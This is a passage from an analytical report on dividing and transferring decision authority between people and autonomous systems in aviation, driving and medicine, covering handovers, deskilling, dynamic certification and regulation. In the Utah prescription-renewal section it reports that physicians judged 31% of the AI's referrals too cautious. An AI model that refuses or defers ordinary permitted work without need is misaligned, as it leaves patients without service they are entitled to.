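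Two models from 2026 deal with checking directly. In Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person who already has the final say can accept the AI's answer or work out her own. Let *P*ₐ and *P*ₕ be the probabilities that the AI and the person are right, *R* the reward for a right answer, *L* the penalty for a wrong one, and *c* the cost of the effort. She does best to accept the AI's answer when

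*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − *c*/(*R* + *L*)

If the effort of checking is equivalent to a tenth of the combined stakes, a person will rationally accept advice from an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than she is. She does so because checking isn't worth the effort to her, not because she is biased or misinformed.

Holstein and colleagues proposed a bonus for correct independent answers and tested it on 180 people who classified distorted images. A bonus paid only where the AI had low confidence reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved the combined results of person and machine. A fixed bonus for every image led some participants to pursue the bonus rather than accuracy. The payments were small and the task was simple, so the experiment is weak evidence about surgeons, whose decisions have much higher stakes.

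The second model adds an intermediate option, in which a worker lets the AI do the task and then checks the result. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find that small differences in how well people check can completely change what they do, because each worker either does the whole task herself or delegates all of it.

In their main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more to her than a failure, so delegating without checking lowers her average payoff by 1.4 units, before counting the effort she saves. If that effort is worth more than 1.4 units to her and checking isn't worthwhile, she will delegate anyway. For delegation to match her own success rate, she would have to catch about 38% of the AI's errors.

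Athey and colleagues' model suggests that people try harder when they have authority. In both newer models, the person already has authority and may still approve bad answers. This fits the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Giving a person the final say improves safety only if checking is easy enough, or matters enough to her, that she does it.

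A third party could also assign control. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained a software manager to choose between a simulated human driver and an automated one whenever the car broke a constraint, such as a minimum distance. When the two drivers were about equally good, the team reached up to 187% of the better driver's score. But the manager then has the most important authority, so a certifier would have to examine it too.

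### Being able to decide and being allowed to

Certifiers usually ask whether a machine makes good enough decisions. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an article by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, argues that a machine's authority is a separate question, because the machine may be capable of a decision that nobody has authorised it to make. In the article's example, a thunderstorm blocks the route of a pilotless air taxi above a city while communications are failing and another aircraft is entering the same corridor. Even if the onboard AI can calculate a safe new route, someone must have decided beforehand whether the AI, a remote operator or air traffic control may choose it.

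Yi proposes five conditions, which aren't yet part of any international rulebook. The machine must have permission to make the decision, and there must be evidence that it performs well within its domain. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the decision and any handover. Someone has to check whether the permission still holds when the weather, data or software changes, and a person or organisation must be able to explain and correct what the machine does. Regulators would then divide decisions into those the machine may make alone, those that need human confirmation, and those it may make alone in an emergency, with human review afterwards.

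How to certify a system and who should have the final say are separate questions, but the answer to one affects the other. If the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) only gave warnings, certifiers could tolerate more false alarms, because a pilot could ignore them. Since it takes the controls, they need evidence that it rarely does so without cause. If a surgeon may override a robot's decisions, the certifier needs evidence about her decisions as well as the robot's. A certificate should therefore state who has authority over each type of decision and include evidence for that arrangement.

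### Which conditions favour each party

Average accuracy is a poor basis for settling disagreements. Suppose a robot and a surgeon each have to judge whether a structure is safe to cut. The robot is right 95% of the time and the surgeon 85%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the robot is right is

(0.95 × 0.15)/(0.95 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 77%

When it is safe to stop, either the surgeon or the robot should be able to stop the operation, even if the robot is more likely to be right. Suppose the surgeon wants to stop, the robot would cut, and the robot has a 77% chance of being right. If a needless stop causes a loss of 1 unit and a wrong cut a loss of 100, following the robot has an expected loss of 23 units, and following the surgeon 0.77. Stopping is also the better choice when the robot wants to stop and the surgeon would cut. An irreversible step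 should therefore need both to agree. These rules would cause more interruptions.

This solution isn't available when stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft close to the ground or an operation with heavy bleeding. Either the person or the machine must then have the final say. The machine is the better choice if the person has too little time to act or may be incapacitated, the machine has only a narrow question to decide, and its false interventions are rare or do little harm. The case for the machine is also stronger if other people or machines rely on it to behave as agreed, as with TCAS.

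The person should have the final say if she has time to investigate and has information the machine lacks. The 85% above is an average over all cases, and it doesn't apply to a surgeon who can see swelling that the robot's planner ignores. The person should also prevail when the machine's sensors may be faulty, or when it is outside its operating domain and the evidence for its accuracy no longer applies. MCAS acted within seconds on a narrow question, but it relied on a single sensor, so the pilots needed an override that lasted longer than five seconds.

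## How should authority pass from people to machines over time?

A surgeon who can see swelling that a robot's planner ignores should have the final say today, but that may change once the planner accounts for swelling. A transfer of authority is a lasting change in who is entitled to make a kind of decision, as when a state lets software renew prescriptions that doctors used to renew. It differs from a handover, which passes control between person and machine during one operation, as when a driver takes the wheel after an alarm. After a transfer, the person often makes fewer decisions but remains responsible for emergency handovers, which become rarer and harder.

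### How quickly can a person take over?

People often have too little time to react when an autonomous system suddenly needs them to step in, according to Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. They cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't predict her path correctly or slow down. The design relied on the person behind the wheel to take control, but that person was looking at her phone.

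An attentive driver would have had less than 5.6 seconds to react. Suppose a car travels at 18 metres per second (about 40 mph) and brakes at 7 m/s². It covers about 101 m in 5.6 seconds and needs 23 m to stop, so the driver has to start braking within about 4.3 seconds. If the software takes the first three seconds to identify the object and only then sounds an alarm, the driver has 1.3 seconds to look up, understand the scene and press the pedal.

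The delay can be much longer when nobody is on board. Thieme and colleagues describe two incidents in San Francisco in 2022. In June, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped and blocked a street for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. In September, one stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes before an employee arrived. Nobody was hurt, but stopping to wait for a human is a poor fallback if an ambulance is behind the car.

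A person who takes the controls may also use them badly. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had the right procedure and still crashed. Using the controls well can be harder from a distance, because someone steering a ship from an onshore control centre may miss cues that a crew on board would notice.

These cases show how handovers fail, but not how often, because successful ones are rarely investigated. They do suggest that a handover is a reasonable safeguard only if the machine can keep everyone safe for as long as the person needs to take over. A stitching robot can usually hold still while the surgeon examines the bowel. A car on a motorway can't wait for its driver in the same way, so it needs its own fallback, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder.

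### The learner driver and its critics

Fiazza and Fiorini compare the machine to a learner driver, which suggests that it should gain authority in steps as it proves reliable under supervision. This approach is appealing because the supervisor can correct mistakes while the developers collect evidence for the next step.

Critics doubt that autonomy advances along a single line. Thieme and colleagues warn that autonomy levels generally assume a linear progression, which can make switching between person and machine seem simpler and safer than it is. A surgical robot might be better than a surgeon at spacing stitches but much worse at recognising unusual anatomy. Raising its autonomy level because it stitches well would also give it authority over decisions about anatomy.

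A partly autonomous system can also be harder to supervise than one with no autonomy. At higher levels of autonomy, the person has fewer tasks, but Thieme and colleagues note that these may be critical to safety and require much more attention and effort. A driving instructor stays alert because beginners make frequent mistakes, and stops supervising once the learner passes. The supervisor of a fairly reliable machine may have to watch for rare mistakes for years.

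The invented figures below show how progress could make an operation more dangerous for a while:

| Stage | Machine errors per 1,000 operations | Share the supervisor misses | Uncorrected errors per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Middle | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Late | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| No supervisor | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The machine improves at every stage, but patients are worst off in the middle. A certifier who looked only at the second column would approve each step. The real figures could be quite different, so a certifier needs to measure the third column rather than assume supervision stays as good as it was at the start.

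Developers can avoid the dangerous middle by extending the machine's operating domain instead of its autonomy level. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but only in certain cities, and the company can add places one at a time. Passengers never have to take over. Developers still need evidence before the first driverless journey, and collecting it with human test drivers, like the one in Tempe, brings the supervision problem back.

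Some roles should arguably never pass to a machine. Suppose a patient can have her bowel rejoined, with some risk of a leak, or live with a permanent opening in her abdomen. A robot might estimate the risk better than any surgeon, but that doesn't entitle it to decide which outcome she should prefer.

The case for a permanent human supervisor is weaker. Thieme and colleagues object to designs that give the operator whatever the technology can't handle, or that keep an operator so that someone is legally liable. A permanent role should be one that people can perform well, and people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours.

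### Automation wears away the skills of its backup

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the parts they couldn't automate. The operator no longer practises the job in ordinary work, yet has to step in when something unusual happens. Operators therefore need more training than before, and the rest of the time they have the exhausting task of monitoring the system.

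As a machine improves, people get less practice at taking over from it. Suppose a surgeon does 200 robot-assisted operations a year. If she has to take over in one of every 100, she practises twice a year. If the robot improves until she takes over in one of every 1,000, she practises once in five years, probably on a harder case. If her chance of failing in a takeover rises from 5% to 30% as a result, making takeovers ten times rarer reduces harm only from 50 to 30 cases per 100,000 operations.

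There is some evidence that doctors' performance declines in this way. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 1,443 procedures that doctors performed without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and the association remained in an analysis that included patients' age and sex.

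All 19 doctors were experienced. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the drop. The patients, the doctors' workload or the choice of which procedures to do without AI might also have changed. The Decoder reports calls for more rigorous studies and notes that this one covered a single AI system and only highly experienced doctors. The study provides no evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

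It also doesn't separate lost skill from changed habits. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspects over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. A doctor used to a screen that marks suspicious areas may search less carefully without it, even if she can still recognise an adenoma as well as before. Reminders and feedback might correct a habit quickly, while a lost skill would need practice.

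Even if AI did cause the whole drop, hospitals might still be right to use it. If AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, and regular use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, patients as a group benefit as long as doctors work without AI in fewer than 40% of procedures. But a hospital that switches its AI off after a fault can't assume that its doctors will perform as they did before they had it. A safety case that counts on them as backup should use their current detection rate without AI.

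### Certificates that can widen or narrow

A single approval, granted before the machine enters service, doesn't fit a gradual transfer well. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose revising the approval throughout the system's life. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the certificate as a set of permitted pairs, each made up of a use and a context. If *P* is the current set, a review removes the pairs *R* that no longer look safe and adds the pairs *A* that have enough new evidence:

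*P*(new) = (*P* without *R*) together with *A*

An invented certificate for the bowel-stitching robot shows how this could work:

| Use and context | First certificate | After a successful trial | After a cluster of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer stitching, healthy bowel | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Single-layer stitching, mildly swollen bowel | Not permitted | Permitted if the surgeon approves the technique | Not permitted |
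| Single-layer stitching, severely inflamed bowel | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The leaks occurred only in swollen bowel, so the regulator withdraws one permission and leaves the robot in use for healthy patients. With an ordinary certificate, the regulator would face the harder choice of withdrawing the robot entirely or leaving it in use for everyone.

The stitching robot can't build up a record on swollen bowel until someone permits it to operate there. Dynamic certification deals with this through early, transitional and confirmatory testing. For this robot, the stages could be simulation and animal tissue, then a closely supervised trial, then routine use with monitoring. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that testing might seem completely intractable when the system, its use and its context can all change. They propose combining tests with formal models, because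 a model can show which new contexts matter most and a test can reveal errors in the model.

This makes the approach more practical, but a relevant condition may still go unlisted. If nobody has identified swelling as relevant, the certificate will have a single row for "bowel". Dynamic certification lets regulators split the row after the first leaks, but only if someone records how swollen each patient's bowel was. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), a later paper on the approach, emphasises real-time monitoring and a record of past decisions, both of which would help.

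Software updates are a common reason to revisit a certificate. Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, looked at how driving standards handle updates. They found 27 documents that standards bodies had issued or reconfirmed between 2016 and 2022, and evaluated 14 of them. Only seven of the 14 provided for updates to a certified system without repeating the whole certification. These typically call for the developer to document the change, test it thoroughly and monitor the car on the road. The others left it unclear whether a certificate remains valid after, for example, an update that lets the car recognize a new traffic sign.

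The count somewhat exaggerates the gap, because several of the 14 were narrow test methods, such as one for lane-keeping assistance, that might reasonably leave updates to another standard. It also describes the documents as they stood in 2022, and regulators have since developed ways to approve some updates in advance, particularly for medical devices. But even a standard that covers updates may allow an easily overlooked shift in authority, where an independent body decides that the original system is safe but the developer decides that later changes are.

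Kusnirakova and Buhnova want software to keep checking whether a certificate is valid in the current situation. They also suggest rating validity on a scale instead of as valid or invalid, and downgrading a car's certificate if other vehicles report suspicious behaviour. Continuous checking is sensible. A scale would need clear cut-offs, because a surgical team has to know whether it may use its robot today. Reports from other vehicles are riskier evidence, since a faulty or malicious car could send false ones.

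### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying a staged transfer of authority with real patients. In October 2025 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI for a year to renew prescriptions, with a possible extension of up to 12 months. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title. The AI checks the patient's identity and current prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

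| Phase | Patients | Who checks the AI's decisions | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | A licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | The AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians, and technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Licensed physicians review every decision afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
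| 3 | Everyone after that | Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

In every phase, the AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician.

The conditions for moving to the next phase are much vaguer, because the agreement names the measurements but sets no thresholds for them. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It added that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase 2 can begin, but gave no figure for that either.

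The agreement also does not specify what would send the AI back a phase. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan to correct the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time. The state could presumably order a return to phase 1 by changing the safety protocol, but no error rate or type of incident requires it to do so.

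Reaching 250 patients is weak evidence on its own. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no serious harm in 250 patients supports a rate of serious harm below 1.2%, and finding none in all 1,250 from the first two phases supports a rate below 0.24%. The trial covers about 190 drugs, so phase 1 averages little more than one patient per drug. The signed agreement doesn't set a separate threshold for each class of medication, although an early report, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, described it as 250 prescriptions per class. A per-class threshold would be a considerably stronger test.

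Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious.

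The 9% isn't an error rate, since a missing laboratory result may turn out to be normal. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements in about the first three months as minor-to-moderate risk at most and recorded no serious incidents. But the physicians judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. They also work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes.

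The same 9% would have different consequences in later phases. In phase 1, the physician can get the missing result before the patient receives the drug. In phase 2, the prescription has already gone to the pharmacy. In phase 3, if the rate stayed the same, 90 of every 1,000 renewals would involve such a question, and the monthly sample would include only about five to nine of those 90.

The trial was still in phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare reported these results. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. By October 2026, Utah's programme had grown to include pilots from three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

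### What a transfer rule should contain

A defensible rule would first limit each transfer of authority to decisions the evidence covers. Utah's list includes both cetirizine, an allergy tablet, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. A wrong decision about apixaban could lead to a stroke or serious bleeding, so a good record with allergy tablets shouldn't count as evidence for letting a system renew apixaban. The state could transfer renewals one group of drugs at a time and leave some groups with physicians permanently.

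The rule should also set the evidence threshold before the trial starts. For each group of drugs, the state could define a failure as a renewal that an independent physician rates as a moderate risk or worse. It could require 300 renewals in a row without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1%, or 3,000 for drugs where 1% is too high. The physician should decide before seeing the AI's decision, because otherwise their agreement may partly reflect automation bias. A major software update should restart the count unless the developer can show which decisions it leaves unchanged.

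A reversal condition can rely on much less evidence than an expansion. If the true failure rate were 1%, three or more failures in 50 renewals would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so a regulator who saw three could reasonably restore review before issue for that group of drugs without waiting for proof. Regulators who check the total after every renewal will see more false alarms, so they need to fix the checking points in advance or set a stricter limit. The sample also has to be large enough to detect failures. A 5% sample misses 19 out of 20 failures, which may be acceptable for allergy tablets but is hardly acceptable for apixaban.

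Finally, people have to keep the skills they would need to take authority back from a machine. A hospital that uses AI for colonoscopies could schedule a share of them without it, track each doctor's detection rate, and retrain anyone whose rate falls. Patients in the unassisted group may get a less thorough examination, so hospitals should use simulators or recorded cases where those test the same skill. The need is less urgent for prescription renewals while most doctors still do them by hand. It would grow if the AI took over most renewals in the state, because returning to phase 1 would then require hundreds of physicians with recent practice at a task they had largely stopped doing.

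## What do regulators require, and whom do they hold responsible?

Utah set the terms of its prescription trial in an agreement with one company, but most makers of autonomous machines have to satisfy general rules. These rules differ in what an authority assesses, what users must be told, who has the final say and how later changes are approved. By October 2026, some were legally binding, while others were drafts or advice that a manufacturer could ignore.

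### Aviation: classifying AI by its authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. In the 2024 edition of its concept paper, a level 1 system informs or advises a person, who makes every decision and carries it out. A level 2 system can select and carry out actions itself, but the user oversees it and can override it at any time. A level 3 system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or isn't involved (3B).

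Engineers normally check aviation software by tracing it back to written requirements, which doesn't work for a neural network that learned from examples. EASA therefore wants "learning assurance", which is evidence that the developers found and corrected errors in the learning process. They have to show that the training data are complete and representative, and that the model also works on data it wasn't trained on. This is a step towards certifying how the machine decides, because it covers how the machine learned, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to follow a particular decision.

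EASA limits the resulting risk by keeping learned software out of the most dangerous functions. Aviation software has an assurance level from A to E, and A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. This limit works only if the hazard analysis is right. Boeing classed a failure of MCAS on the 737 MAX as "major", which normally corresponds to level C, so the limit would not have excluded a learned version of MCAS with the same mistaken classification.

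The concept paper also distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Developers, certifiers and investigators need technical detail, while pilots and controllers need information they can understand in time to use it. This distinction is consistent with the experiments in which extra detail about a machine's reasoning made users worse at catching its errors.

All of this is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, which cover machine learning at levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal would forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. This is sensible because the evidence for one version may not apply to the next.

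AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its replies by 10 September. A second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* says EASA had planned it for 2026. The guidance can have legal force in the meantime. According to EASA, certification projects already apply the earlier concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a specific product.

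In June, EASA (2026) published the third edition of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. It covers level 3 and describes operations in which the user is remote or absent. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), says the paper describes two forms of oversight at this level, remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system alerts her, and delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system does the job of a watchful human. Delegated oversight resembles a runtime monitor and would miss the same unforeseen problems.

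The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted by Halldale, wants humans to remain the only decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. This caution is reasonable while there is little operating experience with learned systems, but it would be too strict as a permanent rule, because a machine may be the only one able to act in the last seconds before a crash. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve AI systems at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, or at level 3B before 2050.

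The FAA has proposed four categories for automation in American aircraft, based on whether the automation can do a task, whether the pilot has to supervise it, and whether the pilot can do the task herself. The last criterion is a useful addition because a pilot who can't do the task is a poor backup, even if she can override the automation.

### Roads: approving behaviour

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is binding. It sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, and the approving authority looks mainly at what the vehicle does. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, identifies three ways in which the regulation deals with systems that nobody can fully inspect:

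- It restricts each vehicle to an operating domain.
- It tests the behaviour of the whole system in traffic scenarios instead of examining how individual components work.
- It relies on road tests and on surveillance after the vehicle is on the market.

Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about autonomous vehicles. Regulators keep adjusting the rules and the technology after release, so the public become subjects in an endless experiment.

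The numbers support the first part of this criticism. The regulation mentions an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, which a thousand vehicles running day and night would need more than three years to accumulate. No authority can collect that evidence before approval, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. Regulators also monitor new medicines after approval, but patients generally know they are taking one, whereas pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the road with automated cars.

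If the public are part of an experiment, they should at least learn its results. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from the European road-safety group ETSC, calls for an EU agency to collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings. Investigators have done this for aircraft for decades, and their reports are why so much is known about MCAS.

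In 2026 members of the United Nations agreed on approval rules for self-driving cars. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* says in summary that the cars must be at least as safe as a human driver, and calls the demands on their driving skill modest. The draft that a UN working group approved in January combined a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring in service. New UN vehicle rules usually take at least half a year to enter into force, and they bind only the countries that apply them.

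Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself. According to Mondaq, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it "with a view to immediate driving intervention". A car that needs a person ready to take the wheel can't be authorised, however well it usually drives, so developers can't rely on a passenger's vigilance as a safeguard. Many parts of the Act were not yet in force in early 2026.

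The government's draft Statement of Safety Principles defines what "safely" means. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reports that the draft requires automated vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The draft contains ten principles about observable behaviour and no numerical targets. Parliament must approve the final version. The standard is higher than that of the average driver, so a crash record like Waymo's, which is compared with ordinary drivers, wouldn't be enough to prove compliance.

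The industry group ITS UK supports the draft, but its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. That request is justified. An assessor can measure how much room a car gives a cyclist, but two assessors might disagree about whether it "anticipated" the cyclist unless somebody defines the term. Before approval, metrics for behaviour would also be more useful than a target for deaths, which no developer could show it had met.

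### Medicine: whether the doctor can check

In the United States, the FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, which falls largely to state medical boards. A robot that makes medical decisions doesn't fit neatly into this division. The FDA usually clears a new device if the manufacturer shows that it is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. This assessment covers hazards and performance but doesn't require the decision process to be interpretable.

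However, for some software, federal law makes the doctor's ability to check a recommendation the deciding question. Decision-support software isn't a medical device at all if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

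The last condition is close to a test of whether the doctor has real authority. If she can check the software's advice, the law treats the decision as hers and the FDA does not regulate the software. FDA guidance excludes software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, because a doctor in a hurry can't properly review the reasons for its advice. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

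The weakness of this rule is that it depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so software could meet all four conditions even if most of its users miss its errors. In the X-ray experiments, doctors could see which areas had influenced the AI and still accepted much of its bad advice. Surgical robots don't qualify for the exemption because they act on the patient and usually analyse images as well.

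Manufacturers have to give users adequate directions for any medical device. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on what else to explain about machine-learning devices, such as their performance, limits and, where possible, the logic behind their results.

The FDA has the clearest system for changes made after authorisation. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

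For the bowel-stitching robot, the plan could include retraining the camera software to recognise swelling and set a minimum accuracy on a fixed set of images. The manufacturer could then release the update as soon as it met that minimum. But the FDA should separately assess any change that lets the robot choose the stitching technique for swollen bowel without the surgeon's approval, even if the software passes every test in the plan. Such a change transfers authority from the surgeon to the robot and could alter the device's intended use.

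IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives manufacturers guidance on medical equipment with some autonomy. It splits a decision into four functions and shows how dividing those functions between person and machine affects risk and usability. It doesn't set a maximum degree of autonomy or specify who should have final authority.

### The EU AI Act

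Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems in many sectors. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret and use its output properly. The system's instructions for use must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop the system.

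*Better together* points out that Article 14 describes the main purpose of oversight as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act doesn't explicitly say that oversight is also meant to protect human autonomy. If oversight is mainly a safeguard, authorities should judge it like any other safeguard, by whether it prevents harm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicts that tests will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a surgical robot has a stop button, but it would take an experiment with planted errors to show whether surgeons press it in time.

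*Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for paying little attention to human overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it still sets no figure for how many errors they must catch.

Manufacturers have more time to prepare than the EU AI Act originally gave them. The European Commission had expected most high-risk rules to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). The EU Council gave final approval to these changes in June 2026 (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*).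 Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly bought itself time. The delay would be useful if authorities spent it working out how to test human oversight.

The Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends EU aviation law. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response. Like the FDA, the Act allows changes that an assessor has accepted in advance. Other substantial modifications require a new assessment.

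### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in October 2026 | What is assessed | What users must be told | Who has the final say | How later changes are approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules, with guidance already in use | Hazards, training data and the learning process | The system's limits, and timely explanations of its results | The user | Through controlled updates, with no learning in service |
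| EASA, level 3 | Draft guidance | The same, plus oversight without a user on the spot | Depends on whether there is a user | The machine, with a remote human safeguard at 3A | No binding procedure yet |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Behaviour of the whole vehicle, and the manufacturer's safety management | An operating manual for owners, operators and passengers | The vehicle, though passengers can request a safe stop | The authority extends the approval or requires a new one |
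| UN rules of 2026 | Agreed, not yet in force | Safety case, safety management and behaviour | How to use the system safely | Depends on the vehicle's design | Through national authorities, with monitoring in service |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Binding law, partly in force; safety principles in draft | Behaviour, against a careful and competent driver | When to take back control | The vehicle, until a transition period ends | The responsible company must keep the vehicle up to standard; details to follow |
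| FDA device rules | Binding law, with guidance on the details | Hazards and performance | Directions for use | Usually the clinician, depending on the cleared use | By a new application or a plan agreed in advance |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Guidance | Hazards linked to the degree of autonomy | Advice on usability only | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Design and documentation | Purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight measures | A human overseer must be able to override | By a new assessment, unless the change was accepted in advance |

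None of these regimes certifies decision-making in the way that Fiazza and Fiorini propose. EASA comes closest because it reviews the learning process, while the road rules set requirements for the result. The table also shows that regimes require an override much more often than they require evidence that anyone can use it well.

### When the supervisor takes the blame

The law can hold people responsible by making them pay compensation or by punishing them. Both can fall on the wrong person if someone supervises a machine in name only. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

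After the 2018 crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the test driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. US accident investigators had also faulted Uber for assessing its risks inadequately and supervising its test drivers poorly. The case is an imperfect example, because she could have watched the road instead of her phone, but Uber was relying on her to do a job that people do badly.

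The worry is stronger when even an attentive supervisor can't tell that the machine is wrong. For example, tissue could hide the tumour from a surgeon approving a kidney robot's next cut. Blaming her would be unfair and would give the developers less reason to improve the robot's estimate of where the tumour is.

EASA's level 2 carries this risk because the system may decide and act automatically, yet the user "consistently remains accountable for the operations". That is fair only if the user can notice a bad decision in time. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. The paper leaves some questions open, including who remains responsible at level 3.

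### Britain's user-in-charge

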